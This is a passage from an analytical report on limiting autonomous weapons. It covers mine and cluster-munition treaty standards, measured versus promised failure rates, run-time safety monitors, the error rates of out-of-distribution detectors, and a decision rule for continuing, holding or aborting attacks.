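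The one-hour limit for drifting mines also limits the area they can reach. In a two-knot current, a mine drifts less than four kilometres before it must be harmless. The rules for mines that break their moorings and torpedoes that miss take effect at an event instead of after a set time, which is better when the event marks the moment the weapon leaves the situation people planned for.

The convention had large gaps. States without suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and the rules apply only if every state in the war is a party. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since, and that it does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it. But the article also finds that the convention influenced customary law.

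On land, the CCW's Amended Protocol II of 1996 set numerical standards for mines. The protocol entered into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* page. It distinguishes self-destruction, in which a mechanism destroys the mine, from self-deactivation, in which the mine stops working because an essential component, such as its battery, runs out permanently. Neither requires an order from a person. A deactivated mine still contains explosive, so somebody has to find and remove it.

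The standards apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10 percent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines and 1,000 fail to self-destruct in time, the back-up must therefore disable at least 990 of those, leaving no more than ten working after 120 days.

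That multiplication is correct only if the self-destruct mechanism and the back-up fail independently, and a cold night or a rough landing could damage both. The protocol's percentages also apply to how manufacturers design and build the mines, so a state can comply without anyone counting the live mines left in a field.

Exceptions weakened the standards further. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines need not meet them if they lie in a marked, fenced and monitored area and the army clears them before it leaves. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". States could also delay compliance for existing stocks by up to nine years.

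A cluster munition scatters many small bombs, or submunitions, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans these weapons, but its definition excludes munitions with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. The CBU-105 has 40 submunitions, so it does not qualify for this exclusion.

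The exemption therefore treats a submunition's ability to find its own target as a safeguard. This makes sense for the problems the convention addresses, which are explosions spread across a wide area and unexploded submunitions left on the ground. But this ability does not protect the people on a bus if the submunition detects the bus as its single target.

### Promised and measured failure rates

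During the negotiations, some states wanted to exempt submunitions with a self-destruct mechanism or a failure rate below 1 percent. Their best example was the Israeli M85, reputed to be the most reliable submunition of its kind. British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74 percent would fail. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) studied places in southern Lebanon where Israel had fired the submunition in 2006. At the three sites with enough evidence for firm conclusions, the failure rates were at least 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent, or 13 to 16 times the British figure.

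British forces had fired 102,802 of these submunitions in Iraq. At a failure rate of 0.74 percent, about 760 would have failed. A bomb disposal expert who worked there recalled finding two to four unexploded submunitions in the area covered by each shell, which would mean 4,000 to 8,000 in total. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the high failure rate was not confined to Lebanon.

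The Lebanese sample is biased, as King and colleagues acknowledge. Clearance teams reported a site only if they found unexploded submunitions there, so the study missed strikes that left none. But this can't explain most of the gap. Each shell carried 49 submunitions. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, about 61 percent of shells would leave no unexploded submunitions, and the others would leave 1.26 on average. A researcher who looked only at sites hit by a single shell where unexploded submunitions remained would measure a rate of about 2.6 percent, still far below 10 percent. The study also left out shells that had failed to open properly, and including them would have raised the measured failure rate. The ground in Lebanon was also mostly hard, which suited the fuzes.

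The way the submunitions failed matters more for autonomous weapons than the exact percentage. The M85 had an impact fuze and a self-destruct mechanism in case the fuze failed. King and colleagues found that some submunitions were damaged before they were armed, either as the shell ejected them or when they collided with one another, so neither mechanism could work. In other cases a faulty explosive component may have disabled both. Tests had hardly examined the self-destruct mechanism, because they took place on hard ground, where the impact fuze usually works and the self-destruct mechanism is not needed.

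US land mines from the 1991 Gulf War show a similar gap, though the evidence is less clear. *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the US watchdog group POGO, draws on *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. The promised failure rate for self-destructing mines was 0.01 percent, which would have left about 12 unexploded among the 118,000 that US forces reportedly used. POGO reports that the actual rate was higher than expected and that other government studies had found rates of 7 percent or more for some of these mines. The Department of Defense objected that the draft GAO report had confused mines with other unexploded ordnance, making the mines look less reliable than they were.

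The Pentagon may have been right about some of the count, but the promised failure rate of 0.01 percent was very hard to support. To show with 95 percent confidence that a mine fails no more than once in 10,000 times, engineers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Another American mine, the MOPMS, had problems much earlier. According to court documents cited by Human Rights Watch, 40 percent of its anti-personnel mines were hazardous duds. Human Rights Watch also reports that scientists could not build a device to check each mine's self-destruct mechanism with complete accuracy.

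Tests can also be too pessimistic. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) mentions rockets that had a 23 percent dud rate when the Army tested them after cooling them to minus 25 degrees Fahrenheit. The Army had not retested them at the temperatures of the Gulf War. A test result is reliable only for conditions like those of the test, and nobody who sets limits before launch knows exactly which conditions the weapon will meet.

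The dispute about the M85 has resumed since Lithuania withdrew from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) republished the study and rejected claims that newer submunitions had solved the problem. The organisation clears unexploded submunitions and campaigns against their use, so it is not neutral, but its point about numbers still holds. If only 1 percent of the roughly four million submunitions fired into Lebanon in 2006 had failed, about 40,000 would have remained unexploded.

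Image recognition software is very different from a mechanical fuze, so there is no reason to expect its error rate to rise by the same factor in combat. But it can also fail for a cause that was absent from the tests, and a back-up that uses the same camera may fail with it. Planners who use the wrongful-attack model should therefore run it with a much higher error rate than was measured in the tests, and reduce the area or the number of weapons if they can't accept the result.

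### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its operators

The preset limits are part of a wider scheme in the SIPRI and ICRC report. Boulanin and colleagues divide the means of control into controls on the weapon, controls on the environment where people use it, and human–machine interaction, which mainly means supervision. They think users need all three, in proportions that depend on the situation, to have "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects.

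The scheme closely matches the terms of the wrongful-attack model. Controls on the weapon reduce the area, the chance of misidentification and the number of attacks. Controls on the environment reduce the number of look-alikes, for example when a navy declares a zone closed to civilian ships or an army puts up fences and warning signs. Supervision reduces the share of mistakes that end in harm. If an operator catches four out of five mistakes in time, the expected number of wrongful attacks in the first example falls from 0.1 to 0.02.

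Supervision takes more people than military planners might hope. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots, that requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload it carries, and one safety officer. Supervising 12 loitering munitions with one payload each would therefore take 25 people. An army that buys autonomous weapons to reduce staffing is unlikely to assign that many, and if it assigns fewer, it should not count on them to catch four out of five mistakes.

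Controls on the environment depend on whether people can observe an area, predict what will happen there and keep others out. Armies have long put fences and signs around minefields, but these did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 states agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In a town, it may be impossible to keep out every civilian vehicle that fits a target profile. Boulanin and colleagues add that even with an exclusion zone, the people who use the weapon still have a legal duty to judge whether an attack is lawful.

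The authors worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air with experts at a workshop, and found no combination of controls that would suit every case. They think a person would probably have to supervise or directly control every attack by a weapon that targets people, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. They accept that weapons that target objects may not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the other controls make users certain enough that civilians are not at risk. CAPTOR seems to be such a case, but a loitering munition that searches for trucks near a road is not.

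An enemy can also end supervision by jamming the link. In the example, the expected number of wrongful attacks then rises from 0.02 back to 0.1, and the operators can no longer shrink the area or shorten the mission to compensate. Planners who expect jamming should therefore choose limits that would be acceptable without supervision. For these conditions, Boulanin and colleagues recommend stricter limits on targets and a fail-safe that stops the weapon, destroys it or sends it back if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area or time. The fail-safe works only if the weapon can detect that this has happened.

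## Whether the weapon can tell that it has crossed a limit

A fail-safe that sends a weapon home when it leaves its permitted area has to detect that the weapon has left. Limits on time, position and number of attacks are fairly easy to check, because a clock, a navigation system and a counter measure these quantities directly. Other limits depend on facts that no sensor measures, such as whether civilians are present, whether a person is surrendering or whether a building has lost its military use. Software has to infer these facts from images, heat or sound, and it can get them wrong even when every sensor is working.

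| Limit | How the weapon can check it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Compare a clock with the preset time | The clock restarts at zero after a power failure |
| Number of attacks | Count each release | A restart erases the count |
| Position | Compare a navigation reading with the boundary | The reading is missing, inaccurate or false |
| No civilians present | Look for people and civilian vehicles | People are out of view or resemble soldiers |
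| No attack on a person surrendering | Look for signs such as a white flag | The sign is ambiguous, hidden or rare in the training data |
| Target still in military use | Compare the scene with earlier observations | The building looks the same after soldiers leave |

### Limits that a sensor can measure

Limits on time and the number of attacks are the easiest for the weapon to check. Even a cheap quartz clock drifts by less than a second in an hour, and a counter only has to register each release. The main danger is a restart that sets the clock or the counter back to zero. Designers can store both values in memory that survives a loss of power, and block further attacks if either value is missing.

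Position is harder to check because weapons often depend on satellite signals, which are very weak by the time they arrive. An enemy can jam these signals by drowning them out, or transmit false ones. Jamming leaves the weapon without a reading, which its software can detect. But a receiver that accepts a false signal produces a plausible position, and the monitor, comparing that position with the boundary, may miss that the weapon has crossed it.

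Inertial navigation, which estimates position by adding up the accelerations and turns since launch, needs no outside signal, but its errors grow with time. A designer can use it to check the satellite reading and can shrink the permitted area as the uncertainty grows. If a weapon may attack within 10 kilometres of a point and its position is uncertain by 1 kilometre, the monitor should treat 9 kilometres as the boundary. If the inertial and satellite positions differ by more than their known errors, the monitor should treat the weapon as possibly outside the permitted area.

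Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground, does not act while a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that without this safeguard, an undetected navigation failure might cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Engineers can also add "reasonableness checks", which reject readings outside a plausible range. These work well against broken instruments but less well against an opponent who supplies believable false data.

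To enforce an area limit, the monitor has to check the target's position as well as the weapon's own, because a munition just inside its area can detect a truck outside the area and fly towards it. This adds the error in measuring the truck's distance and direction to the error in the weapon's own position.

### Limits that require interpretation

A weapon would check for civilians with a classifier, software that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Limits on target type also depend at least partly on a classifier. A sensor can measure a vehicle's length, heat and speed, but identifying it as a tank requires an inference from those measurements.

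A classifier learns what things looked like when its training examples were collected. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that it will become less accurate as a war goes on, for instance because armies change uniforms or the legal definition of a combatant changes. They offer no tests of this, but it is hard to see how a classifier could avoid the problem without new examples.

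The training examples may also be too few. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software reportedly learned to capture fixed targets from more than 800,000 image frames. Those frames would make about four to nine hours of film, which they doubt is enough for software that will probably kill people. Running time seems a rather harsh measure, because 800,000 carefully chosen stills can show far more variety than nine hours of film. But a large number of frames isn't very reassuring either, because classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of about 1.4 million labelled photographs for image recognition research, still mistake many unfamiliar objects for familiar ones.

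No number of images will help if the relevant fact is not visible. A covered truck looks the same from above whether it carries soldiers or farm workers. A sensor would have to observe soldiers leaving a school to establish that they had gone. Surrender is meant to be visible, but a vehicle's crew may have no way to signal it to a munition overhead, or may not know that the munition is there.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

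Engineers have a well-developed method, called run-time assurance, for keeping a system within measurable limits even if they do not trust its control software. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex, not fully verified controller with a simpler backup controller, a run-time monitor and a switch. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers safely and to update control software while a system was running.

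The system repeats the following steps many times during a mission:

1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as flying straight on.
2. The monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict the state that the action would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup, starting from that state, could still keep the vehicle within its limits.
4. If it could, the switch lets the action through. If not, the switch gives control to the backup.

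Auto GCAS is a system of this kind, with a human pilot as the complex controller. On the F-16, the backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other designs keep the backup in control until a person has looked into the problem.

The third step matters because a vehicle can still be within its limits when it can no longer avoid crossing them, like the earlier car that was going too fast to brake before the wall. A monitor that checks only whether the weapon is currently inside its area will therefore act too late.

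Suppose the munition from the earlier example is flying towards the edge of its area at 50 metres a second. It needs four seconds, or 200 metres, to turn away, and the monitor checks its position twice a second. The munition covers 25 metres between checks, so the monitor can let it fly on only if it is at least 225 metres from the edge, which leaves 200 metres at the next check. At any shorter distance, the backup has to turn the munition away at once. If the munition's position is uncertain by 100 metres, the monitor should add this to the margin, raising the threshold to 325 metres.

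The proof that this works is short. Let *S* be the set of states from which the backup keeps the vehicle within its limits from then on, and let *F(x, u)* be the state that follows state *x* after action *u*. The rule is:

*take the proposed action u if F(x, u) is in S; otherwise take the backup's action*

Suppose the vehicle starts in *S*. Any action that the monitor accepts leads to another state in *S*. If the monitor rejects an action, the backup takes over and, by definition, also keeps the vehicle in *S*. The vehicle therefore never breaks a limit. This holds for any complex controller, even a neural network or a random number generator. The controller could also learn during the mission, as long as the learning does not affect the monitor or the backup.

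*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, treats complete verification of realistic learning systems as still out of reach. The run-time layer it describes limits what the learned controller may do instead of proving that the controller is safe. Its monitor does not become harder to verify as the controller becomes more complex.

Engineers do not necessarily have to verify the backup in advance either. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that step. The backup keeps producing new escape plans, and if one fails the check, the system can still follow the last one that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe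 commands.

The vehicle still needs a final state in which it is safe. A car can stop and wait, and a helicopter can hover or land. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers may use a circle that it can safely keep flying. But a munition will eventually run out of fuel, so its backup also needs an acceptable way to end the flight.

### What the proof assumes

The proof is about a mathematical model, and it holds for a real weapon only if the model predicts the weapon's movements accurately or includes a margin for its errors. The weapon also has to start in a recoverable state, its switch and controls have to work, and the monitor's sensors have to measure accurately where the weapon is and what it is doing. Finally, the limit has to be expressible as a condition on things the monitor can measure. "Stay within 10 kilometres of this point" is such a condition, but nobody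 can write a formula for "no civilians are present" in terms of position, speed and time.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, state the assumptions behind one such proof, for a self-driving car. Their monitor uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a simple geometric method to detect obstacles in the car's path. The method is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx + b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the method. From this, engineers can calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The guarantee holds only if the brakes work, no sensor fails and obstacles do not move towards the car.

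The guarantee also covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. That is enough for a car, which should not hit anything. But a weapon is supposed to hit some objects and not others, so a monitor that checked its choice of target would have to identify the object, and nobody has managed to prove that such an identification is correct.

A monitor is also less useful if it depends on the system it checks. Bansal and colleagues worked out which outputs of the learned software their monitor may use. Suppose a faulty component feeds the car's main obstacle detector and causes it to miss an obstacle. A monitor that does not use that component will still catch the mistake. If the monitor uses it too, the chance of an unsafe action rises from zero to *f₁ × f₃*, where *f₁* is the chance that the detector's fault leads to an unsafe action if nothing stops it, and *f₃* is the chance that the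 component's fault also misleads the monitor. Bansal and colleagues therefore prohibit this arrangement, but they let the monitor use the learned software's estimate of where the lanes are, because obstacle detection and lane detection do not depend on each other's output.

Even so, only the software is independent, and both programs may use the same sensors. The proof avoids the problem by assuming that no sensor fails. That assumption may be reasonable for a car on a clear day, but much less so for a weapon whose opponent is trying to blind or deceive it.

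Sharing a sensor with the target classifier can make a monitor much less effective. Suppose the target classifier mistakes 5 percent of buses for trucks, and a second classifier, acting as the monitor, overlooks 10 percent of those mistakes. If the two fail independently, only 0.5 percent of buses get past both. But if all the mistakes come from haze in front of a camera that both use, the monitor may overlook all of them, and 5 percent of buses would get past both. A monitor with a different kind of sensor, such as radar, would avoid some of these shared failures, but it would not help much with a bus that is shaped like a truck.

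### Scores, thresholds and misplaced confidence

A monitor can estimate whether an input resembles the examples the classifier learned from, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. It cannot simply check whether the classifier is right, because a monitor that could do this would be the better classifier. But if the input looks unfamiliar, there is less reason to trust the classifier's result.

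A detector gives each input a score, with higher scores for more familiar inputs, and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass, so the detector raises false alarms on the other 5 percent. They then measure how many unfamiliar inputs also pass, which are called misses. A higher threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

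The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, but this can be high for an object that belongs to none of its classes. Suppose a classifier knows only tanks and trucks, and its camera picks up a bus. The software gives each class a number for how well it fits, say 6 for truck and 1 for tank. The usual formula then converts these into confidences that must add up to 100 percent:

*confidence in truck = e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹) ≈ 99 percent*

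The 99 percent means only that the bus fits "truck" much better than "tank". It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it could be just as high if the bus fit both labels poorly.

A well-calibrated classifier can still fail to recognize that an object is unfamiliar. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90 percent of the time when its confidence is 90 percent, but engineers measure this on familiar inputs. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) trained classifiers to sort foods, for example into 12 varieties of wheat. The classifiers were right 93 to 96 percent of the time, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on average. The researchers then used the classifiers' confidence to flag unfamiliar objects, with the threshold set so that 5 percent of familiar items were wrongly flagged.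 This method missed 69 percent of unfamiliar foods and 61 percent of non-food objects.

### How much the detectors miss

Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors on these classifiers. The photographs came from a prototype of an industrial sorting machine, which drops items past a camera in front of a plain blue background, so conditions were much better than on a battlefield. With the threshold set to allow 5 percent false alarms, the best detector missed 35.7 percent of the unfamiliar foods and 19.8 percent of the non-food objects. When only 1 percent false alarms were allowed, it missed 54.6 percent of the foods and 36.9 percent of the objects.

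The same detector missed almost none of the photographs unrelated to sorting, and only 0.4 percent of images with simulated faults such as a broken camera. Most of its errors therefore involved objects fairly similar to the familiar ones. But similarity is a poor explanation for some errors, such as accepting 91 percent of wood pellets and 58 percent of cigarette butts when the task was to sort almonds.

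A common summary measure, the probability that a random familiar input will score higher than a random unfamiliar one, makes these results look better than they are. The best detector scored 94 percent on this measure for the non-food objects, but it missed a fifth of them when its threshold was set to allow 5 percent false alarms. A weapon's monitor has to work at a single threshold, so the error rates at that threshold are more informative.

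Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 photographs labeled as one of its 1,000 classes that showed something else, such as an aquarium fish labeled "electric ray". With false alarms held to 5 percent, the best combination of a conventional classifier and a detector missed 64.4 percent of them, and the best method of any kind missed about 51 percent. On the easiest of the older tests, a set of plant photographs, one of the same conventional classifiers missed only 1.2 percent.

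These 655 photographs are an extreme selection because people had already confused them with something else, so a detector would not normally miss as many as 64 percent. But the civilian objects a weapon is most likely to attack by mistake are also the ones that look most like its targets, and an enemy may build decoys. Neither study tested military software or sensors. Their results mainly show that an error rate is of little use unless we know how similar the unfamiliar objects were to the familiar ones.

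### Limits on what a detector can learn

Better software will reduce these errors, but there are two obstacles that it can't remove. One is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs may look the same to the sensor. For any detector,

*false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ overlap*

where the overlap is 0 if the two kinds of input never look alike and 1 if a sensor cannot distinguish them at all. With an overlap of 30 percent, a detector that raises 5 percent false alarms must miss at least 25 percent. For the covered truck the overlap is complete. A monitor that raises an alarm on 5 percent of the trucks carrying soldiers will therefore raise one on only 5 percent of those carrying farm workers. It could catch 95 percent of the farm workers' trucks only by raising an alarm on 95 percent of the soldiers' trucks, which is also the rate that *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors, gives for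 one with no useful information.

The other obstacle is that the detector learns only from familiar inputs. It has to accept more than the exact examples it has seen, or it would reject nearly everything. Some of the extra inputs it accepts may be buses, and there is no way to tell how many from the familiar examples. So nobody can guarantee a low miss rate for every kind of unfamiliar input without assuming something about those inputs.

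An experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues shows how much such an assumption can help. They used software that compares images with written labels, and gave it a list of things outside the 1,000 classes. With about 19,600 labels suggested by a language model, the best system missed 51 percent of the unfamiliar images. When the researchers instead supplied the correct labels for the objects in the test, it missed 6 percent. A weapon's designers should list buses, ambulances and combine harvesters in advance, but they cannot list everything that might drive into the area.

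### When most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if breaches are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 missions cross a limit. A monitor that catches 90 percent of breaches will catch 18 and miss 2. If it also raises false alarms on 5 percent of the 980 sound missions, it will flag 49 of them. A weapon that aborts after every alarm will then abort 67 missions, of which 49, or 73 percent, were sound.

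In general, if a share *b* of missions cross a limit, the monitor catches a share *d* of those, and it raises false alarms on a share *f* of the others, then

*share of alarms that are false = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db]*

The result depends heavily on *b*. With the same monitor, 18 percent of alarms would be false if 200 of the 1,000 missions crossed a limit, and 98 percent if only one did. Careful planning before launch makes breaches rarer, so it also makes each alarm less likely to be true.

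The error rates in the two image studies would give worse results. They show how a monitor this accurate would perform in 1,000 missions with 20 breaches, although a weapon's error rates are unlikely to match those of a nut-sorting machine exactly.

| Monitor | Breaches caught | Breaches missed | Sound missions aborted | Share of aborts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, 5% false alarms | 18 | 2 | 49 | 73% |
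| Best detector on unfamiliar foods, 5% false alarms | 13 | 7 | 49 | 79% |
| The same detector, 1% false alarms | 9 | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| Best conventional classifier on the mislabelled ImageNet photographs, 5% false alarms | 7 | 13 | 49 | 87% |

These figures treat each mission as a single check. A monitor that checks every second for an hour has 3,600 chances to raise a false alarm. If the checks were independent, keeping the chance of any false alarm during the mission to 5 percent would require a rate of about one in 70,000 checks. Successive images are usually similar, so the real requirement is less strict. But the per-image error rates that the studies measure can still greatly understate how often a monitor would interrupt a mission.

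### The pressure to loosen the threshold

A monitor that aborts 49 sound missions to prevent 18 breaches may well be worth having if a breach means an attack on a bus. But a commander whose troops are waiting for support will mostly notice the 49 aborted missions. With the detector from the food study, a looser threshold would prevent 39 of those aborts but miss about four more breaches.

Similar pressure exists where much less is at stake. Krumpl and colleagues write that rejecting 5 percent of good items is usually unacceptable in practice, and recommend judging detectors at 1 percent. Bansal and colleagues designed their monitor because an earlier one was too cautious. In a simulation with an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the earlier monitor stopped the car in nine of ten harmless runs. Once the monitor could use information about the lanes, the car completed seven of ten. In a separate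 test with an obstacle in the car's own lane, both versions prevented every collision, though in only ten runs each. Adding lane information was therefore a better remedy than loosening a threshold.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false takeover would probably cause pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that a takeover in the last 1.5 seconds before it was too late to avoid the ground would not disturb an alert pilot. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins or turn the system off.

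A weapon has no obvious equivalent of those 1.5 seconds. Its camera gets a better view of the target as the weapon approaches, but that view may still be ambiguous at the last machine stop. The people who set the threshold also have different incentives. A pilot who switches off Auto GCAS risks his own life, whereas an operator who loosens a weapon's threshold risks the lives of people on the ground. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. An operator can see that a munition has come back without attacking, but nobody may ever learn that another hit a bus if the link is down.

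Loosening the threshold can be justified. A monitor that catches nine of 20 breaches is better than one that operators have switched off because it kept aborting their missions. But the unit that loses the missions should not make that choice on its own. An army could require approval from outside the unit for any change, and have each weapon record what led to an alarm, as Auto GCAS records every takeover. Investigators could then find out how many alarms were really false. To find breaches that the monitor missed, they would still need to examine the places the weapons attacked.

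### Which breaches a monitor can detect

A weapon can reliably detect that its time has run out or that it has made its permitted number of attacks. It can also detect that it has left its area, as long as it has an independent check on its position and treats any uncertainty about that position as a breach. Run-time assurance can prevent most such breaches before they happen. Detectors are already good at noticing some inputs that look nothing like the training data, including those from certain broken sensors.

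Autonomous weapons cannot yet reliably recognise an unfamiliar civilian vehicle that resembles a military one. They are even less likely to recognise a surrender or a target's loss of military use, because the evidence may never reach the sensor. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that an attack is lawful.

Commanders can partly avoid this problem by replacing a limit that requires interpretation with limits that a sensor can measure. For example, instead of relying on the weapon not to attack when civilians are present, they can restrict it to a closed zone for the next ten minutes. A monitor can enforce that restriction very well. But the restriction protects civilians only if the commanders were right that none would enter the zone during that time, which the monitor cannot check.

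## Whether to continue, hold or abort

When a monitor raises an alarm or the link to the operator fails, an autonomous weapon can continue the attack, hold (delay the attack and seek human input) or abort. Nobody knows for certain at that moment whether the attack would be wrongful. The weapon's designers and commanders have to write the rule for choosing before launch, and decision theory offers a simple one.

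### The threshold rule

Leaving holding aside for now, let *p* be the probability that the attack is wrongful, *H* the harm it would then do, *V* the value of a rightful attack, and *C* the cost of aborting. *H*, *V* and *C* have to be in the same unit. A weapon that continues achieves *V* with probability 1 − *p* and causes *H* with probability *p*. A weapon that aborts costs *C* either way. Continuing therefore has the better expected result if

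*(1 − p)V − pH > −C*

which is the same as

*p < (V + C) / (H + V)*

Suppose a wrongful attack would do 100 units of harm, a rightful one would do 10 units of good, and aborting would do 1 unit of harm. The weapon should continue only if *p*, the probability that the attack is wrongful, is below 11/110, or 10 percent. If aborting is dangerous and would do 12 units of harm, the threshold rises to 22/110, or 20 percent.

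| Situation | H | V | C | Continue only if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Aborting is dangerous | 100 | 10 | 12 | 20% |
| Harm ten times as great | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Target five times as valuable | 100 | 50 | 1 | 34% |

Under this rule, a monitor's alarms can be worth acting on even if most of them are false. In the earlier example, 73 percent of alarms were false, so an alarm meant a 27 percent chance that the mission had crossed a limit. If crossing a limit makes the attack wrongful, the chance of a wrongful attack is also 27 percent, well above the 10 percent threshold, and the weapon should abort.

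The hardest number to estimate is *p*, because the classifier's own confidence is a poor guide to it and tests may not resemble the battlefield. If engineers can say only that *p* is between 2 and 30 percent, the rule does not give a clear answer, and it seems wiser to use a figure near the top of the range.

### The value of waiting

Holding is useful because a delayed attack can often still go ahead later, while nobody can undo an explosion. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value".

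Suppose that *p* is 8 percent, just low enough for the weapon to continue. Holding costs 1 unit in fuel, time and exposure to enemy fire, and gives the operator time to find out for certain whether the attack would be wrongful. The expected results, with the other numbers from the first example, are:

- continue: 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2
- abort: −1
- hold: 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 1 − 1 = 8.1

Holding is by far the best option, although continuing would be right if the weapon could not hold. More generally, if holding reveals the truth at a loss of *D*, it is better than continuing when *D* is less than *p(H − C)*, and better than aborting when *D* is less than *(1 − p)(V + C)*. With these numbers, holding is best for any *p* between about 1 and 91 percent.

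Few operators will learn for certain whether an attack is wrongful. If the second look catches 80 percent of wrongful attacks and mistakenly calls off 10 percent of rightful ones, the expected result of holding falls to 5.5. If the second look is perfect but the target has an even chance of escaping during the delay, the result is 3.1. Holding is still better than continuing in both cases. But if nobody learns anything during the delay, holding has no benefit and lowers the expected result by 1 unit.

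The weapon also has to start holding before the last machine stop. The munition in the earlier example needs 200 metres to turn away from a truck, so it cannot hold within that distance. An interceptor that has to hit a missile within seconds may not be able to hold at all.

A hold has to end eventually, if only because the fuel runs out, so the weapon needs a rule for what to do if the operator has not answered by then. If the rule is to attack, the hold only delays the attack, and the weapon carries it out using older information. People may have arrived since the operator last saw the target. In the example, *p* has to rise by only a little over two percentage points before the weapon should no longer continue. Aborting is therefore usually better when a hold ends without an answer.

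### Who sets the numbers

The threshold depends on the values chosen for *H* and *V*. The person who chooses them will normally belong to the military that wants the attack to succeed, and the people on the bus have no say. If a commander rates the harm of hitting them at 50 units instead of 100, the threshold in the first example rises from 10 to 18 percent. Someone outside the unit should have to approve these values, as with a monitor's alarm threshold.

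*V* can also change after launch. Destroying a truck full of ammunition may be worth a great deal during a battle and very little once the battle is over. An operator with a working link can send the weapon the new value, but if the link is lost, the weapon will keep using the old one.

The law of war prohibits attacks on civilians however much the attacker would gain. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most states but not the United States, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. In the last row of the table, a weapon could continue despite a 33 percent chance that it was about to attack the wrong people, because the intended target was valuable. It is hard to see how that could be lawful. So *p* should also have a fixed ceiling, whatever the target's value, and the weapon should continue only if *p* is below both the ceiling and the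 threshold.

### Whether proportionality can be a number

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a military target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so two reasonable commanders can agree on every fact about an attack and still disagree about whether the harm would be excessive.

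This is a good reason to doubt that software could calculate proportionality, but designers still can't avoid numbers. Any fixed threshold implies a judgement about how harm compares with value, even if nobody has written it down. If *V* is 10, *C* is 1 and the weapon aborts whenever *p* is 5 percent or more, its designers have in effect set *H* at 210, or 21 times the value of a rightful attack. Writing this figure down would at least let lawyers and commanders object to it.

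Militaries already use estimates of civilian deaths to determine who must approve a strike. A commander may, for example, need a superior's approval for any strike that is expected to kill more than a certain number of civilians. Someone still has to decide whether the deaths would be excessive, and that depends on what the attack would achieve at that point in the battle. A weapon without a communications link is unlikely to have that information.

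The numbers are therefore more useful for choosing and checking a rule before launch than for having a weapon weigh lives against military advantage during the mission. The weapon can still apply a cautious version of the rule. The duty to cancel (abort) an attack on a target that proves not to be military also covers attacks that would do excessive civilian harm. Additional Protocol I allows attackers to suspend (hold) the attack instead.

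### When aborting does harm

An armed munition that breaks off its attack still has to come down somewhere, so aborting isn't necessarily safe. If it explodes over a town, the fragments may kill people. If it crashes without exploding, someone may find it later, as people in Lebanon found unexploded submunitions. *C* should measure these dangers, which exist whether or not the original target was a rightful one.

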